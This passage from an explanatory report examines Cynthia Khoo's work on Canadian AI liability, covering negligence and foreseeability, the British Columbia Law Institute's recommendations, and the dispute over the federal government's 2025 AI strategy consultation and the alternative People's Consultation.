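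The abstract also questions the habit of calling such harm "unintended". A company may not have intended or foreseen a result, but the test in negligence law is whether the result was *foreseeable*, meaning that a careful company in the same position would have anticipated it. In *The zero on the phone*, an account of the conference, Grossman (2020) reports that Khoo often found the potential harm had been known and ignored.

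This finding helps plaintiffs but complicates the theory. If a company knew of a danger and ignored it, the harm was foreseeable and ordinary negligence law can cover it. The new concept matters most when nobody could have predicted the harm. According to the abstract, this may happen with unsupervised machine learning, where software finds patterns in data without labelled examples. But making a company pay for harm that no careful company would have anticipated comes close to liability without fault.

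### A negligence claim, step by step

A hypothetical case, which is not Khoo's, shows where a claim would face difficulty. A video platform ranks videos by how long people watch, lets anonymous users post replies and pays creators by the view. Each feature is common in the industry, but together they make it profitable to post attacks on Indigenous women who speak about politics, and the ranking software shows those attacks to the viewers most likely to join in. After the features are combined, the number of these women who suffer a serious psychological injury from online abuse each year rises from 100 to 150.

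**Duty of care.** An injured woman must show that her relationship with the company was close enough for it to owe her a duty. The company would argue that she is trying to hold it liable for other people's speech, which Canadian courts have been reluctant to allow. She would answer that she is suing over the company's own ranking and payment decisions. A court could still refuse to recognize a duty for policy reasons, such as a fear of unlimited claims.

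**Standard of care.** She must then show that the company failed to act as a reasonable company would have. Each engineering team can say that its own feature followed normal practice. Courts treat industry practice as persuasive but not decisive, so she could argue that a reasonable company would also have tested the features together. An intersectional reading could matter here because a test that reported average effects on all women, or on all Indigenous users, might miss a serious effect on Indigenous women.

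**Causation.** A woman suing the company must usually show that, on the balance of probabilities, she would not have been injured if the company had taken reasonable care. The design caused 50 of the 150 injuries, so if these figures are the only evidence, the chance that it caused any particular woman's injury is one in three. All 150 claims would fail, including those of the 50 women injured because of the design. If the total had risen from 100 to 300 instead, the chance would be two in three and every claim would pass this step, including those of the 100 women who would have been injured anyway. Records showing how a woman's attackers found her could settle the question, but the company holds them.

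The harm must have been reasonably foreseeable, meaning a "real risk" and not a "far-fetched" one. The result depends heavily on how broadly the court describes the harm. Any large platform can foresee that some users will harass women, but it is less obvious that a careful company would have foreseen that this combination of features would make this group a profitable target. In *Rankin's Garage*, a leading Supreme Court decision, the court found that a garage that left a car unlocked with its keys inside could not reasonably have foreseen that a young thief would drive recklessly and cause an injury. A platform would cite that case, and the plaintiff would point to any earlier complaints or internal warnings.

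A successful negligence claim can compensate serious and prolonged psychological injury, but it does little about the loss to public debate when women stop speaking. That loss falls on a community, so no single plaintiff can claim it. A regulator like the one Khoo proposed in her work for LEAF is better placed to deal with it, because it could act without tracing each injury to its cause.

### The British Columbia recommendations

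Khoo later sat on a British Columbia Law Institute committee that considered many of these problems for AI in general. The institute formed it in November 2021, with seven members from law, engineering and medicine and an observer from the provincial government. The committee's nine recommendations, published in April 2024, are collective work, and how far they match Khoo's own views is unconfirmed.

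The committee decided to keep fault as the basis of liability. Under the alternative, strict liability, a victim would need to prove only damage and causation. Most responses to the committee's consultation leaned towards strict liability, at least for high-risk systems. The committee feared that strict liability would make insurance unaffordable, and that companies would have less reason to improve if they had to pay however careful they were. The insurance concern is serious, but the argument about incentives is weaker because, as one respondent pointed out, a company that must pay for every injury still saves money by causing fewer of them.

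The committee recommended that courts look to national and international best practices and regulatory standards when assessing the standard of care, and it declined to write a fixed list of duties. It described practices that already had wide support, including independent validation, continuous monitoring, good-quality data and logs of what a system does. Looking to best practices would help a plaintiff when an industry's usual practices are poor. One respondent had noted that actual practice may fall well short of published guidelines.

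Proof is especially difficult when a system is too opaque for anyone to explain its output. The committee recommended that a court be able to infer that a lack of reasonable care caused the harm if three conditions are met:

- The plaintiff has proved that the system's output caused the harm.
- The evidence as a whole shows neither that the defendants took reasonable care nor any explanation of the system's behaviour consistent with such care.
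- The system's characteristics make it unreasonable to expect the plaintiff to identify the specific act or omission responsible.

The inference does not apply if the defendant proves it took reasonable care. An earlier draft also required the developer of a complete system to explain the system's behaviour before trial, or else disclose enough for the other parties to form their own theory. The committee dropped this requirement after respondents objected that such disclosure might be technically impossible or breach confidentiality agreements. A plaintiff must therefore pay for a whole trial before learning whether the inference will apply. The inference would not help the women in the example, because they would not meet the first condition.

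The recommendation on foreseeability is closest to Khoo's paper. Courts would consider the risk that a system might behave unpredictably and cause harm in an unknown way, given its known attributes, its intended use and other predictable uses, including misuse. A developer could no longer escape liability merely because nobody had predicted the particular malfunction. The British Columbia Law Institute cites Khoo's draft alongside a similar proposal by the American writer Yavar Bathaee. Under that proposal, if an opaque system acts autonomously, a court would ask whether deploying it that way could foreseeably cause harm, even if nobody could have foreseen the specific injury.

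The committee also set a limit, under which courts would not judge a developer by dangers it could not reasonably have discovered before release. A developer that later learned of such a danger would have to warn users. This is fair to developers, but it leaves the first victims of a new kind of failure without compensation.

It is unconfirmed whether any Canadian court or legislature has adopted the recommendations. The federal AI bill, which the committee thought might eventually supply some standards, lapsed. In the best-known Canadian ruling, issued in February 2024, shortly before the report, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable for misinformation its chatbot had given a customer (Lifshitz, 2024, *BC Tribunal Confirms Companies Remain Liable For AI Chatbot-Created Information*). The case was comparatively easy because the customer could point to the false statement and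 nobody had to explain how the chatbot produced it.

The harder cases are likely to involve AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Abungu (2026), writing about American negligence law, expects developers to argue that they took reasonable care and could not have imagined what their agent did. Under the committee's approach, developers could still argue that they took reasonable care, but arguing that they could not have imagined the agent's actions would help them much less.

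### Discrimination and automated management

The committee also addressed discrimination by AI systems. Canada has no general tort of discrimination, and human rights statutes cover only listed grounds such as race, sex and disability. Software can disadvantage people on other grounds, or use a seemingly neutral fact, such as a postal code, as a proxy for race. The committee proposed treating a company's failure to take reasonable steps to detect and correct biased output as negligence if the resulting discrimination causes actual damage and is either illegal or not justified by reasonable business practice. A court would presume the damage if the company intended the discrimination, or knew of the bias and deliberately left it uncorrected.

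Khoo had discussed a more radical proposal, by Marc Canellas, at another We Robot conference. Canellas argued that complex systems of people and software create gaps in which no plaintiff can prove liability, and he proposed redefining intentional discrimination and applying strict liability to it. Khoo commented that it isn't necessary to understand the inner workings of such a system. Her comment is consistent with judging a system by whom it harms, but it is not an endorsement of strict liability.

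What Khoo asked employers or regulators to do about algorithmic discrimination or worker surveillance during her time at Georgetown is unconfirmed.

Existing law and the committee's proposal differ in how they would apply to automated management, in which software sets schedules, measures pace or recommends discipline. If a warehouse's software marks down anyone who pauses for more than five minutes, a worker whose disability requires longer breaks can already bring a human rights complaint in Canada without proving that the employer meant to discriminate. A worker marked down for arriving late because of an unreliable bus route probably has no such complaint. Under the committee's proposal, that worker could sue for lost wages, but the employer would have a good defence if penalizing lateness was a reasonable business practice.

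## Public participation in Canada's AI policy

Khoo has also tried to influence the rules governments make before harm happens, whereas negligence and human rights law mostly deal with it afterward. She did this most visibly in a dispute over how the federal government consulted the public on AI.

### The lapsed bill and the "national sprint"

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of Bill C-27, was Canada's first attempt at a comprehensive AI law. It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when prorogation ended the parliamentary session before MPs had passed it.

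After the April 2025 election, Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), Solomon launched a 30-day consultation that September to prepare a new national AI strategy. The industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, took responses from 1 to 31 October, mainly through an online survey. Solomon also named a task force of experts to write reports on themes such as commercialization, infrastructure and safety. The Internet Society (2025) noted that the government had promised the strategy by the end of the year.

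### The open letter

Opponents of the consultation, which became known as the "national sprint", organized a joint letter to the ministers and the task force. On 24 October, a week before the survey closed, Mckelvey (2025), in *Public opposition to 30 AI Sprint / People's Consultation on AI*, asked fellow academics to sign it. Mckelvey explained that people and groups who had been active on AIDA were leading the effort. Khoo signed the letter, but her part in drafting it is unconfirmed.

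The text, BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, lists ten kinds of harm, including software that discriminates in hiring, sexual deepfakes and the water and energy that data centres use. The signatories accepted that AI may be beneficial in specific cases, but thought the government should ask whether each use justifies its human, environmental and democratic costs. They refused to take part in the consultation and made three demands:

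- The government should extend the deadline to 2 February 2026.
- It should reconstitute the task force to represent the public more equitably and to deal with threats from AI.
- It should rewrite the survey, which the signatories thought used leading language and put business interests first.

The complaint about time was well founded. A small charity or volunteer group may need weeks to consult its members before it can write anything. The law professor Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, observes that the task force was also supposed to report within about a month, but its reports did not come out until early February. The public got no extension. The government published its summary of the responses on 2 February, the date the signatories had proposed as a deadline, and released the strategy four months later. It probably had time to grant at least a shorter extension than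 the one they requested.

ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reprints the survey questions, which partly support the complaint about their wording. Seven of the 26 concern commercializing AI or building up Canadian companies, and one of these asks what would make "our champions own the podium". Three concern safety and public trust. None mentions human rights, privacy or AI's harm to the environment, and none asks whether the government should prevent any uses of AI. But the questions were open-ended, so people could reject their assumptions, and the safety questions did ask about risks and regulation.

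Industry was also prominent on the task force. All three members assigned to commercialization led technology companies. The four assigned to safety and public trust were an engineering dean, the director of a research centre on media and democracy, a law student, and the chief AI officer of Cohere, a Canadian company that develops AI models. The task force had 26 members when the government announced it and 28 by the end. According to Scassa, the government hurriedly appointed one of the late additions, a Black law student, after a large group of Black scholars protested that the task force had no Black members.

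Sources differ on the number of signatories to the letter. The published text lists 41 organizations and 123 individuals, a total of 164, consistent with the "over 160" that the organizers cited in January 2026. Khoo put the total at 275 in an email of 30 March. The organizers probably kept collecting signatures after they published the letter, but the date when the other 111 signed is unconfirmed. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG, 2026) refers to "160 civil society organizations", but three-quarters of the signatories on the published list are individuals.

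### How the People's Consultation worked

The letter also announced an alternative, the People's Consultation on AI, which opened on 21 January 2026. Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada’s 30-day rapid sprint* (2026) describes three ways to take part. People new to the subject could make a basic submission, and those with expertise in AI or another relevant field could make an advanced one. Communities could also hold small gatherings, which the organizers called micro-consultations, and send in the results.

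The organizers wrote guides for each level, with optional questions and background material. They extended the deadline from 15 March to 23 March, and the consultation ran for about two months, twice as long as the government's.

On 30 March Khoo emailed the submissions to Carney, Solomon and Industry Minister Mélanie Joly on behalf of the working group that ran the consultation. She copied other ministers, officials and parliamentary committees. There were 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). Twelve came from micro-consultations, according to Marita (2026), who took part in one and forwarded Khoo's email to a mailing list. Khoo asked the ministers to acknowledge receipt, but it is unconfirmed whether they did.

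In its submission, the Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association asked for mandatory equity and human rights assessments of public sector AI systems, and for transparency about AI in immigration, policing and national security. One suggestion from a micro-consultation by the AI Ethical Futures Lab was to tax corporations that benefit from adopting AI. Several submissions cited a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company behind ChatGPT had deactivated the shooter's account over violent activities but had not told the police. After a quick look through the collection, Marita found that many submissions raised similar issues, such as regulation, privacy, copyright and the environment.

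Khoo told the ministers that the October consultation had missed these contributors' views because some lacked the capacity to respond and others stayed away in protest. The People's Consultation added new contributors and more detailed proposals, but the government had already heard many of its themes from others. ISED received close to 300 papers and letters outside the survey, and its summary of those from non-governmental organizations includes calls for human rights protections, independent audits and safeguards for marginalized groups.

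### What the two consultations can show

The government's consultation had far more participants. ISED counted over 11,300 respondents and called it the largest public consultation in the department's history. Respondents gave about 64,600 answers, so on average each answered fewer than six of the 26 questions. About 83% said they were responding as individuals, and 19% said they represented Canadian businesses.

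Neither consultation drew a representative sample, because people chose whether to take part. A large number of volunteers doesn't correct for this. If people who worry about AI are twice as likely to answer a survey as people who don't, they will be over-represented whether 100 or 10,000 people reply. Quebec also seems to have been under-represented in the government's survey. It has more than a fifth of Canada's population, but only 7.6% of the 3,132 respondents who gave a location were there. Most respondents gave no location, so the true share could be different.

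The government's results help identify concerns shared by very different respondents. Its summary reports strong skepticism about generative AI and demands for strict regulation, even though the survey gave more space to commercial questions. It is therefore hard to dismiss these concerns as coming only from the activists who boycotted the survey. The results do not measure what share of Canadians holds any of these views.

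The 65 submissions to the People's Consultation are even weaker evidence of how common an opinion is, although a single one may represent an organization or a roomful of people. They are more useful as evidence of particular problems and possible remedies. One detailed account of how an immigration system treats applicants can justify an investigation. In their launch statement, published by the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA), the organizers said that the submissions would support a response to "the threats posed by AI", a framing more likely to attract critics than enthusiasts.

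Opinion research is a better guide to what the public thinks. The government's strategy cites surveys in which 34% of Canadians consider AI good for society, 36% consider it harmful and half regard it as a threat to humanity. These figures support the signatories' claim that public concern is widespread, but they do not show that most Canadians reject the technology.

The launch statement also complained that AI was assessing the survey responses "rather than public officials", which was an overstatement. ISED used four commercial language models to sort the answers by theme, but people checked the work at several stages. The department reported that the system put at least 90% of responses in the right category. If the error rate was close to 10%, about 6,500 answers were misclassified. Errors on that scale could easily hide a rare complaint raised by a small community, though they are unlikely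 to hide a common one.

The summary's two main academic critics were more concerned with how it presented disagreement. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist ran the task force's 32 reports through two AI tools and compared the results with the government's account. He found that some experts wanted regulation quickly while others feared that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian companies, but the summary presented trust and safety as a settled goal. His method shared some of the government's weaknesses because it also relied on AI summaries. Scassa noticed a similar softening in the account of the public's views. Respondents had called for strict regulation and penalties, but the conclusion described a "general consensus" on certification standards, audits and AI literacy. She did credit ISED with publishing the raw data and the task force reports, which let outsiders check its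 work.

### The national strategy

Carney announced the strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), Solomon credits the more than 11,000 submissions and the task force, and writes that the strategy reflects Canadians' "voices, their concerns, and their ambitions". The document does not mention the People's Consultation or the open letter.

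Some of the signatories' concerns appear in it. The government acknowledges that people already use deepfakes as a form of sexual violence, that biased algorithms can harm vulnerable communities, and that AI's harms fall disproportionately on Indigenous peoples and other groups. It promises new privacy and online safety laws, $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute and a certification program for trustworthy products. This overlap does little to show that the People's Consultation had any influence, because respondents to the government's own consultation had raised many of the same issues.

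The main disagreement is about whether wider use of AI should be the goal. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%, and presents safety largely as a way to earn the trust that adoption requires. The signatories wanted the government to decide first whether particular uses did more good than harm. Both positions can lead to the same privacy law, but they conflict when a system is popular with buyers and harms the people it assesses. For example, certification would help a buyer choose a product but give no remedy to a job applicant the product wrongly rejected.

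The strategy's plans for policing contrast with the moratoriums Khoo proposed in 2020. The government plans to work with police and security agencies to test and deploy AI faster for purposes including fraud prevention and threat detection. The strategy does not specifically endorse predictive policing, but "threat detection" is broad enough to cover some of the surveillance tools she has criticized.

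The strategy does not directly replace AIDA. Baker McKenzie expects bills on selected issues, such as deepfakes and the use of personal data to set individual prices, instead of one comprehensive law. The strategy's commitments are also vague. *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (Baxter, 2026) calls it a high-level document that is "light on timelines and details". How well the strategy addresses the submissions will depend mainly on the legislation that follows.

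### Khoo's statements on AI

In the launch statement for the People's Consultation, Khoo said that the people hardest hit by new technology "often see the future first, but are the last to be heard". She based this on earlier enthusiasm for big data, social media and algorithmic decision-making. Her own research gives the claim some support, since women facing online abuse and communities under heavy police surveillance had described these harms well before Canadian law began to address them. That is a good reason to consult such groups early, though their experience cannot settle every question about harms and benefits.

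Khoo also called the government's consultation "a thin veneer for manufacturing consent where they know there is none". The survey's assumptions and the rushed schedule suggest that the government had already decided to promote adoption. The accusation of deliberate deception is harder to support, because ISED reported strong public skepticism and released data that critics could use against it.

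In a more measured criticism, she told the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, that it "didn't really seem like a fair fight" between the public and technology companies worth billions of dollars, according to Citizen Lab's *Want the Federal Government to Hear Your Thoughts on AI?* (2026). She also asked what Canadian "digital sovereignty" means alongside Indigenous peoples' sovereignty over their data and land. The strategy includes a promise to support Indigenous self-determination over how AI is built and used in Indigenous contexts, but it does not specify who would decide if a community opposed a data centre or the use of its data.

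Khoo is wary of the term "AI". In a footnote to their submission on Bill C-22, the federal surveillance bill, Khoo and colleagues wrote that it is "more often than not" a marketing term or a way to advance "a regressive political and economic agenda". They gave no figures to support "more often than not", and still used the term for a group of technologies that includes chatbots and surveillance tools. Their caution is useful in drafting laws, because a rule written for chatbots may not suit facial recognition. In the footnote, they criticize how people use the label but do not deny that the systems work.

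Khoo continued to speak about AI policy after the consultation closed. The Citizen Lab lists a talk for the University of Virginia on 5 May 2026 and another on 22 May at a civil society summit on the AI industry, where she was to discuss the process behind the People's Consultation. It also lists her as a keynote panellist at the Association for Computing Machinery's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. According to the lab's news page, Khoo argued in a 2026 essay in The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, that institutions central to democracy are being reoriented around "the false god of AI".

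There is no known public statement by Khoo on loss of control over AI systems or on extinction risk.
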